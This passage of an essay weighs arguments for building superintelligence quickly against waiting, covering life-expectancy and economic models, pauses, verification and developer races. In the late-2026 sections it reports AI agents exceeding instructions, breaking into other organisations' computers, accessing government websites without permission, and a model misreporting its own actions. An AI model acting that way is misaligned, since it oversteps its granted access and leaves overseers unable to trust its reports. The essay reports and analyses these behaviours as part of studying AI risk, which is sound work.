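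On the other side, some readers object that if every possible future person counts as much as someone alive today, the eight billion people now living count for almost nothing, and parents with cancer must die for the sake of people who may never exist. This is a good reason to hesitate before letting enormous imagined populations decide everything, but not a reason to give future people no weight at all. Even a little weight is enough to lengthen the wait for superintelligence by years.

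### Would people accept the trade?

Bostrom adds in a footnote that the risk x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader noticed that if a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Under the rule, the death of nearly eight billion people would therefore be an improvement.

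Bostrom replies that the simple model shows that life expectancy would rise, but not that the risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The reader answers that anyone who cares about future generations should prefer the lottery, because its survivors could rebuild, whereas a 97% chance of killing everyone would probably leave no survivors.

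Bostrom is right that a rise in life expectancy doesn't by itself make a risk acceptable. But his distinction between killing people and allowing them to die does little to help a developer, who would be launching the system rather than standing by. Inequality is also a strange reason to prefer a gamble in which everybody probably dies. The example is useful because it separates two claims that the surgery comparison conflates: that people would gain on average, and that it is acceptable for someone to impose the gamble on them.

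People's own preferences may not match the model either. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He acknowledges the objection that people are confused about what they really want, but calls it paternalism. Many people also care more about their children's lives than their own, and some don't want to live for centuries.

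Bostrom does consider people's concern for others. An old person may want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but the grandchild may want an earlier one for the sake of the old person, and Bostrom expects the two effects roughly to cancel out. This argument covers only people who are already alive, because his model leaves out anyone born later.

We don't know how most people would choose, and Häggström's 1% is a guess, but there is some evidence about how people regard extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity with one that killed everyone. Only about a quarter judged extinction to be uniquely bad, meaning that losing the last 20% was worse than losing the first 80%. About three-quarters did when asked to assume that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future. So people may not think much about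 future generations until somebody raises the subject, but many care a great deal once they do. Whether developers need people's consent depends on more than what people would choose.

### Wealth and health

Economists have asked a similar question about the wealth AI might create. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that, for each year people use it, raises consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance of extinction. Jones calls his figures for the risk "completely made up" and uses them to show what the decision depends on.

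In the United States, people's choices about safety imply that they value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so a year of life is worth more dollars. In the model, they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 1% of that value then equals the 10% gain.

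How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer. With logarithmic utility, which has a risk aversion of 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their welfare, however rich they are. With a risk aversion of 2 or more, welfare approaches a ceiling as wealth grows.

| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk accepted |
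|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the AI carries a 2% risk per year instead of 1%, people should not use it at all, whichever of these values is right. The benefit justifies a 2% risk only while a year of life is worth less than five times a year's consumption, and in the United States it is already worth six times. Jones notes that poorer people would accept more risk, since they benefit more from extra consumption.

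Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way. Jones (2025) reports that even someone with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a 25% chance of extinction if AI halved the death rate. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 1% chance of dying each year and value each year of life 1% less than the year before. Halving the death rate would then make the rest of their lives worth a third more, which is just enough to justify a 25% chance of extinction.

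Someone who would refuse a 5% risk for unlimited wealth might therefore accept a much larger risk for a cure for cancer. The case for taking large risks with AI then depends mostly on medicine, and on whether the medical benefits would come without superintelligence. Future generations make little difference in Jones's simplest model, because they gain the higher consumption if humanity survives and lose their lives if it doesn't. But the model covers only how much AI to use, not whether to wait for a safer version, so it can't show that anyone needs to hurry.

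### AI as a defence against other catastrophes

People who give great weight to the future may still want superintelligence soon if they think humanity will otherwise destroy itself. In 2023, Aaronson chose 2% as the extinction risk he would accept from AI for the chance to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this figure his "Faust parameter", after the scholar in the legend who traded his soul for knowledge. He also remarks that many other things threaten humanity, which brings his reasoning closer to a desperation argument.

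Häggström objects that 35 releases at 2% each would give a roughly 50% chance of extinction. The 2% figure is therefore meaningless until we know whether it applies to each release or to all 35 together. If it is the limit for all 35, each release can carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. The risks may not be independent, since an uneventful release is some evidence that the next one will be safe too, but this evidence is weak if the next system is much more capable.

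Whether a 2% risk is worth taking depends on how large the other threats are. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years was one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each from nuclear war and climate change. His estimates for everything except AI, including other and unforeseen dangers, add up to about 9%.

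Other forecasters give much lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the typical expert on each subject gave engineered germs a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and nuclear war a 0.55% chance. The typical superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, gave them 0.01% and 0.074%.

The table shows the results of Binder's model with these estimates, again assuming a transition risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Adding the tournament's separate estimates gives only a rough total.

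| Estimate | Background risk per year | Acceptable transition risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all threats except AI | 0.09% | 0.9% | 31 years |
| Tournament experts, germs and nuclear war | 0.02% | 0.2% | 46 years |
| Superforecasters, germs and nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% | 75 years |

On Ord's figures, the background risk would have to be nearly thirty times higher to justify launching immediately. Safety research might well slow down over such long periods, which would shorten the best wait. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* concludes that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. With Ord's background risk, 3% is the right limit on acceptable risk if safety improves by about 3% a year. So Aaronson's 2% is not absurd as a total risk, but the other threats don't give much reason to accept 20%.

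A defender of haste can say that these estimates are old and the danger is growing. In 2024 Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since his book, while the risk from nuclear war had risen. As Bostrom points out, catastrophes that leave survivors also matter to people alive today. For example, a 1% yearly chance of a war that would kill a tenth of humanity adds 0.1 percentage points to the average person's yearly risk of death, which is serious but small compared with the 0.8% from all other causes.

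AI may account for part of the increase. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. They thought safeguards on AI models and checks on orders of synthetic DNA would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. Developers who create a danger by building one AI system can't simply count that danger as a reason to build the next.

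### Growing out of danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, give a more general reason for speed. They suppose that humanity is in a dangerous period when it can make weapons that might destroy it but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls. Faster growth may raise the risk for a while, but it also makes the safer period arrive sooner.

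Suppose a society faces a 0.1% risk of destruction each year during a dangerous period that would last a hundred years at the present rate of growth. The total risk is about 9.5%. If the growth rate doubles and the period lasts only fifty years, the total risk falls to 4.9%. Stopping growth would be the worst choice, because a society that stayed at the dangerous stage forever would eventually be destroyed.

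The argument works better for background risks, such as nuclear war, than for transition risks. If an experiment has a 5% chance of killing everyone, doing it in 2030 instead of 2060 doesn't reduce that chance, and may increase it because people have had less time to prepare.

Superintelligence involves both kinds of danger. Moving faster would shorten people's exposure to engineered germs and nuclear war, but would leave less time to make the launch safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise that speed can backfire if it adds enough risk of its own, or if governments fail to spend on safety as the world gets richer. Their model is therefore a good reply to the view that slower growth is always safer, but it doesn't show that developers should build the most dangerous technology first.

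### Would superintelligence deliver the rescue?

All these arguments assume that a successful launch would bring the promised protection. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would save many lives quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and producing them for billions of people takes time. A superintelligence might discover treatments much faster, but it would still have to learn their long-term effects on people. If an effective treatment for ageing took fifteen years to reach most people, many of those who need it most urgently would die before receiving it, even if the launch went perfectly.

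People might not share the benefits equally either. Bostrom's average assumes that everyone gets the longer life. One reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did. If they lived for 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Bostrom's paper leaves out most questions of distribution. They matter especially for the argument about the worst off, because the poor have a stronger interest in an early launch only if they can expect to receive the treatment.

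Another reader complained that the model treats death as the worst result, when a superintelligence might instead help a few powerful people dominate everyone else permanently. If success would extend life from 40 years to 60, and failure would mean 40 years as bad as ordinary life is good, the highest acceptable risk drops from 33% to 20%. The technology that lengthens good lives could also make the bad years last for centuries, which would lower the acceptable risk much further.

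To work as a defence against other catastrophes, superintelligence would also have to remove more danger than it added. It could help to design vaccines, detect new germs and advise governments during a crisis. But the same abilities would help someone make a germ that vaccines couldn't stop. A government that feared its rival's superintelligence might also attack before the rival could use it. If half the background risk remained after launch, the acceptable transition risk on Ord's figures would fall from 0.9% to about 0.45%, and the best wait would lengthen from 31 years to 38.

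## Are there safer alternatives to building it soon?

Even if superintelligence would cure ageing, anyone who argues from desperation for building it soon must also show that no safer option would work. People sometimes say there is no alternative when they mean that nobody in charge wants to choose one.

Suppose a hospital tells a heart patient that surgery is the only option. It may mean that no drug treats the condition, or that the drug takes a year to work and the patient has a month. In either case the patient really is desperate. But if the hospital doesn't stock the drug because it earns more from operations, it can't use the lack of the drug to justify a dangerous operation.

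The patient can't restock the shelves, though, and may reasonably choose the surgery. Whether an option is available therefore depends on who is choosing. Governments could agree to halt the development of more capable AI, so a government that refuses to try can't claim it had no choice. A single company can't order its rivals to stop, but it can stop its own work and ask for rules that bind everyone.

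### Medicine without superintelligence

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives personal reasons for feeling the urgency. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. Both cases show that people can die when medical progress is delayed, but ordinary medical research produced both treatments without superintelligence.

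Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that sick and dying people probably have a better chance of survival if humanity backs away from superintelligence. They want more research on treatments they find promising, such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines.

Ordinary medicine has a mixed record. Global life expectancy at birth rose from about 46 years in 1950 to 73 today, but much of that gain came from keeping children alive. Nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing in people.

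Even partial success in ordinary medicine would weaken the case for haste, because fewer people would die during the wait. In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait is eight months if the starting risk is 20%. It would grow to three years if medicine cut the death rate by a quarter, and to six and a half years if medicine halved it.

In a more dramatic example from Bostrom, people become confident that medicine will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait fifty years before launching superintelligence, because their risk of dying in that time would be no greater than in ten years at today's death rates. They could decide to wait as soon as they could see the treatment coming. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

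Narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, may speed up this research. In 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published a small trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. AI software had chosen the protein to target and designed the molecule. After twelve weeks, the 18 patients who took the largest single daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while the 17 who took a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That year, MIT researchers also used AI to design two antibiotics that worked in mice against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and the hospital infection MRSA.

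These results show that narrow AI can find promising drugs, but the drugs still need slow trials. Rentosertib has to go through larger and longer ones before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer. A drug designed by superintelligence would face much the same delay, so superintelligence's advantage over narrow AI is smaller than it first seems.

It is harder to say which systems count as narrow. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, the blogger natezsharpe borrows a rule from the physicist Anthony Aguirre that an AI system may have at most two of three properties: autonomy, generality and high intelligence. The post counted the chatbots of the time as acceptable tools because they were general and intelligent but didn't plan and act by themselves.

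Companies have since turned such models into agents that do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is much less likely to develop this way. Narrow AI is therefore a real alternative, but choosing it would rule out much of what the leading AI companies now build.

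Yudkowsky and Soares's third proposed substitute is to preserve the brains of people who die, in the hope that later doctors can revive them. In 2018 a company won a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that the connections between its cells remained visible under an electron microscope. The chemical used to preserve the brain also kills the tissue, and nobody knows how to reverse the process. In a survey of 312 neuroscientists that Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published in 2025, the median estimate was about a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain contains enough information to recreate the person's mind in a computer.

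Yudkowsky says that brain preservation offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence would. That is true, but a dying patient doesn't know whether a superintelligence will be rogue. Suppose the patient has a 30% chance of revival after preservation, and a launch today would cure them if it went well. Preservation gives them a better chance of survival only if the launch is more than 70% likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is higher than that, but a patient who puts it at 20% and wants to survive would prefer the launch.

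Reviving people whose brains have been preserved may also require superintelligence. If so, preservation would let dying people wait for a safer launch, but it would help only those who can get it. So far only a few hundred people have been preserved, while 170,000 die every day.

### Building the same system later

Yudkowsky and Soares would call it a great tragedy if humanity gave up superintelligence forever. But they call "now or never" a "false dichotomy" because humanity could take the time to build it properly. They object that people who want to gamble on it today compare the gamble only with never having it.

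This is a good answer to anyone who cites Bostrom's 97% as a reason to hurry, but not to his models that let people choose a date. With those models, the disagreement is about how long to wait.

Bostrom writes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could eventually help make superintelligence safe. Those people would first have to be born and grow up, so the wait would probably last at least twenty years. At today's rate, about 1.2 billion people would die in that time, or 15% of everyone alive.

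Whether a twenty-year delay is worth the deaths that would occur during it depends on the risk of launching today. If a launch today had a 90% chance of killing everyone, it would save only one person in ten on average. Launching in twenty years would save more of the people alive now even if the risk had fallen only to 88%. If the risk today is 20%, it would have to fall to about 6% for the delay to save more people. If it is 10%, even a perfectly safe launch in twenty years would save fewer people than launching today, as long as only people alive now count.

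Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning when they say that delay would lead to deaths if superintelligence didn't kill "exactly the same people". A year's delay leads to 62 million deaths only if the launch would have saved all of those people. If there is a 90% chance that it would kill them instead, the expected loss from delay is about six million lives.

Defenders of an early launch reply that slower routes come too late for many people now alive. An 85-year-old in a rich country has about six years left on average, and may not live to see either a cure for ageing or a safe superintelligence. That person's death would be a serious loss, and brain preservation is the only alternative that could help them in time. But an early launch would also come too late for many of the oldest people.

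Whether waiting counts as an alternative also depends on how we describe the danger. A launch in twenty years could address the general problem that people age and die, but it can't save a particular person who will die before then. The tribunals that judged Argentina's financial crisis disagreed in a similar way because some described the government's act more broadly than others. Anyone who says there is no alternative should say which people waiting would fail to save, and whether building soon would save them.

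### How a pause could go wrong

Building superintelligence later requires somebody to stop others from building it sooner. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. He calls them plausible but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so the list alone can't show that a pause would do more harm than good.

During a pause, work might move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries. Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. It would also be short, since, according to Amodei, leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

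Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040.

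A pause could also make the restart more dangerous. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for three years, but the number of AI chips doubles each year. When the ban ends, developers can suddenly use eight times as much computing power, and nobody has had a chance to learn from the systems in between. One answer is to limit the hardware as well. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban both the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms.

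Any such agreement has to let countries that distrust each other check for cheating. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. Such monitoring is possible because very few factories make the most advanced chips and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a town.

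Bostrom describes a simpler arrangement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors verify that their biggest AI data centres are idle. Confirming that a data centre is idle is easier than finding out whether a busy one is training a new model or serving customers. Inspectors inside a company could see more. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that outside evaluators with the access of employees could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic has begun working with some outside evaluators, but neither government is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its best laboratories.

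Past agreements give limited encouragement. In a blog post, natezsharpe points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, partly because each could detect a violation. The 1963 ban on testing in the atmosphere greatly reduced fallout, but the tests moved underground and the arms race continued. The Soviet Union secretly kept a large biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Advanced AI development is harder to monitor than nuclear testing and worth far more money.

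Monitoring would probably also become more intrusive with time. If better algorithms halved the hardware needed for a dangerous system every year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to search offices as well as data centres. A ban on algorithm research could slow this, but governments would have to police what scientists study and publish. Bostrom fears that such a regime could lead to a totalitarian future. Supporters of a pause can reply that monitoring a few hundred large buildings isn't totalitarian, though this reply is stronger for a three-year pause than for a thirty-year one.

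Bostrom also worries that a short halt on superintelligence could become permanent. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might be young and healthy enough to prefer another delay. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one country or an international body controlled the decision.

The usual way to keep a pause from becoming permanent is to set out in advance what would end it, such as a particular result in safety research. If nobody can name such a condition, Bostrom's worry is justified. A later generation could still reverse a ban that lasted too long, though that wouldn't help people who had died before then.

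### What developers did in late 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that the world doesn't yet have the technical and political tools to control the pace of AI development, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but didn't call for an immediate slowdown.

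In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI tied the pause to a condition rather than a date, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that condition.

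Days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model misreported its own actions more often than the previous version, started tasks without permission, and tried to use outside services when doing so might be unsafe.

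OpenAI's decision shows that bad test results can stop a release even when a company has already paid for the model and set a date. Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then pause before launch depends on developers being willing to do this. But OpenAI was giving up one product, and a company with a working superintelligence would be under much more pressure to use it. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), OpenAI also planned to train the underlying system further and turn it into new GPT-6 models.

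On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's record stock market debut, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

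The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay to the training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but the estimated postponement is less than a hundredth of a year. The six weeks may still be useful for fixing security problems.

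Rules about how companies use new models may matter more than the date of a single training run. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland predicts that if the company kept to this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the AI Futures Project estimates would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimated delays all come from one group's model and are very uncertain.

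Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". Only the claim that it is infeasible supports a desperation argument. Amodei finds a pause undesirable because AI has great benefits, authoritarian states might build it first, and he believes it can be built safely. These are reasons to reject a pause even if others might accept one. Someone who believes AI can be built safely isn't making a desperation argument, since they deny that the risk has to be so high. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, so he evidently thinks that one company can stop.

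On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit for all AI developers. They would measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and agree not to pass a certain level until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal didn't specify what developers would have to achieve, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. Until developers settle those details, none of them can break the agreement or be held to it.

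OpenAI says in a later statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. It calls on every leading developer to make the same commitment. A developer that does so can't also claim that it has to build superintelligence whatever the risk, because it has already said it would choose not to build it if the alternative were losing that control.

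### What governments have been willing to do

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. These measures could help verify a pause, but the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. It also has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

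The AI Futures Project believes that the American government could already require American companies to slow down, even with little time to prepare. If so, the government has chosen not to. Trump has called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", and said of the competition with China that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". A company can't pass a law requiring a slowdown, even if it wants one, but if it lobbies against such a law, it can't then complain that it has no alternative.

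It is less clear whether a slowdown could include China. The employees who signed the July statement thought the tools for one were still missing, and building them may take years. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't restrict what either may build. China might refuse to go further, or agree and then cheat. The only way to find out is to make an offer it could accept. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity partly because Hungary was still negotiating with its neighbour when it stopped work on the dams, and a government that hasn't tried to negotiate would have an even weaker case.

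## Does the prospect of a less careful developer justify going ahead?

A company that can't persuade its rivals to slow down may still think it should keep going. It may argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, so a careful developer that stops only hands the lead to a worse one. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

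The reasoning can be sound. Suppose a drunk man is about to drive a bus full of passengers down a mountain road, and nobody can take the keys from him. A sober passenger who has never driven a bus normally shouldn't drive one, but everyone is safer if she takes the wheel. This is true only if he would otherwise drive and she is the better driver. How she gets the seat also matters, since a fight over the wheel could be more dangerous than either of them driving.

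### From total risk to marginal risk

The sober passenger considers how much danger she adds to what would exist anyway (the marginal risk), instead of how dangerous her driving is (the total risk). By this standard, even building a system that might kill everyone can count as a safety measure if the danger would otherwise be greater.

Suppose a careless developer, left alone, would build superintelligence with a 30% chance of killing everyone. A careful developer could build it with a 5% risk if it took its time. If the careful developer joins the race, it has an even chance of finishing first. If racing made neither developer rush, joining would cut the overall risk to 17.5%, halfway between the two.

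But each developer now has to hurry because of the other. If haste adds ten percentage points to both risks, the careful developer's becomes 15% and the careless one's 40%. The overall risk is then

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 40% = 27.5%.

Joining still lowers the overall risk, but only by 2.5 percentage points. If haste adds 15 points to each developer's risk, the risks are 20% and 45%, and the overall risk is 32.5%. The careful developer is less than half as dangerous as its rival, but its decision to join has made everyone less safe.

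More generally, let R be the rival's risk if it works alone, b its risk in a race, and a the careful developer's risk in a race. If b is greater than R, joining lowers the overall risk only if the careful developer's chance of winning is greater than

(b − R) / (b − a).

With the smaller amount of haste, it needs a 40% chance of winning. With the larger amount, it needs 60%.

The developer that lowers the risk from 30% to 27.5% can truthfully say that it has made the world safer. But the world still faces a more than one-in-four chance of extinction, and comparing that with a slightly higher risk can't make it acceptable. The comparison shows only that joining the race is better than leaving the rival to develop the technology alone, which may not be the only other option. Suppose an agreement between the two developers would lower the risk to 5%, and joining the race would rule it out. Staying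 out to negotiate is then safer if the talks have more than a 10% chance of success.

### What the example takes for granted

In the example, the rival is certain to succeed. Staying out looks better if the rival might fail and nobody else would then build superintelligence. Suppose one of the two developers is certain to succeed if both compete, but the rival working alone has only an 80% chance. Staying out then leaves a risk of 24%, compared with 27.5% from joining. Joining makes sense only if the rival is at least 92% likely to succeed alone.

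A rival's progress can also depend on the developer that worries about it. A company that learns by copying the leader's products and hiring its staff will progress more slowly if the leader stops, so it would be a mistake to assume that the company would keep up its current pace alone.

The example also assumes that only the winner's system can do harm. For that to be true, the careful developer has to stop the other system from causing a catastrophe after finishing first. If both systems exist and either could escape control, the risks add up instead of replacing each other. With the smaller amount of haste and independent risks, the chance of catastrophe is

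1 − 0.85 × 0.60 = 49%.

Even without haste, the combined risk would be 33.5%, more than the 30% from the rival alone. A careful developer therefore needs a plan for what happens after it wins. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. That may be right, but a developer that relies on this defence has to show both that it will work and that its own system is safe.

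Marginal reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. If a competitor already gives anyone detailed help with making a biological weapon, a second company that refuses to help may protect very few people, because a terrorist can use the competitor's model. But a company's uncontrollable system is still dangerous even if a competitor has already built one.

An argument that works for one new entrant may fail for the next. Suppose a third developer, as careful as the second, joins the race, and each new competitor adds ten points to everyone's risk. If all three are equally likely to win, the overall risk rises to about 33%, which more than cancels the reduction the second developer achieved by joining.

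### When both think they are the safer one

A developer rarely describes itself as the careless one. According to Häggström's history of the AI companies, several were founded by people who distrusted an existing company, whose employees presumably disagreed.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each think that their own unhurried risk is 5% and the other's is 30%. Each expects haste to add ten percentage points, so both calculate that joining the race lowers the risk from 30% to 27.5%. Both therefore join, though at least one of them must be wrong about the risks.

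| The truth about their unhurried risks | Only A builds | Only B builds | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is right: A 5%, B 30% | 5% | 30% | 27.5% |
| B is right: A 30%, B 5% | 30% | 5% | 27.5% |
| They are equally careful: both 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 27.5% |

The risk from racing is the same in every row. It is lower than the risk from a single developer only if that developer is the more dangerous of the two. If A is right, B's decision to join multiplies the risk by more than five, even though B reasoned the same way as A.

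A developer that knows its rival is equally confident of being the safer one should trust its own judgement less. Suppose it concludes that it has only a 50% chance of being the safer developer. The rival's risk is then equally likely to be 5% or 30%, so staying out gives an average risk of 17.5%, compared with 27.5% for joining. Joining would be the better choice only if the developer were more than 90% sure that it was the safer one.

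That is a demanding standard, but a developer could meet it with evidence that outsiders can check, such as a comparison of both companies' safety tests by someone who works for neither. Good intentions and a talented safety team aren't enough, because the rival can usually point to the same things.

### How a race makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of precaution, so 0 makes disaster certain and 1 makes the AI completely safe.

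The teams also differ in their "enmity", or how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is just as happy for someone else to build safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every level of capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. The best level of precautions for each of n teams with enmity e is then

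1 / (n × e),

up to a maximum of 1. Two completely hostile teams take half the possible precautions, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. But if two teams consider a rival's success half as good as their own, they take every precaution and there is no disaster.

The race becomes more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose two completely hostile teams are competing and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The other team is willing to abandon all its precautions to win, so the leader can take precautions of at most 0.2 without falling behind, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 67%, compared with 50% when neither team knows who is ahead. A leader with a large advantage can be careful, but close races are more common and much more dangerous.

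Each of these teams would take full precautions if it were working alone, but cuts them because the others might. If a developer in a race finds its competitors careless, competition may therefore be causing their carelessness, in which case the developer would reduce it by leaving.

The model leaves out several things that could make racing safer or more dangerous. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, but in practice a more reliable system may also sell better. In the model, one team also can't make another safer by publishing its methods, although this possibility is central to Anthropic's defence of its own strategy.

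Amodei calls that strategy the "Race to the Top", in which a successful company with good safety practices puts pressure on other companies to adopt them. Amodei recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies usually took more interest in it afterwards. Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

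Suppose that, in the worked example, haste raises the two developers' risks to 20% and 45%, but the careful developer's published methods bring the rival's back down to 35%. The overall risk is then 27.5% instead of 32.5%, and joining is worthwhile again. Anthropic (2026) offers some evidence of such an effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of it publishing its first in 2023, and some companies have since installed filters like Anthropic's against questions about biological weapons.

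Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. He also thinks the standard at the "top" is still far too low. Mowshowitz notes Amodei's concession that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, wanting to set a good example is a reason to have good practices, but only a weak reason to build more powerful models sooner.

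### Rival states

Governments use the same argument about each other. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and officials fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone.

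This version combines the worry that a rival state would lose control of its AI with the worry that it would keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. China's political system is a reason for the second worry but little reason for the first, since an authoritarian government does not want to be overthrown by its own machines. To show that a Chinese system would be more likely to escape control than an American one, someone would have to compare the safety work of actual developers.

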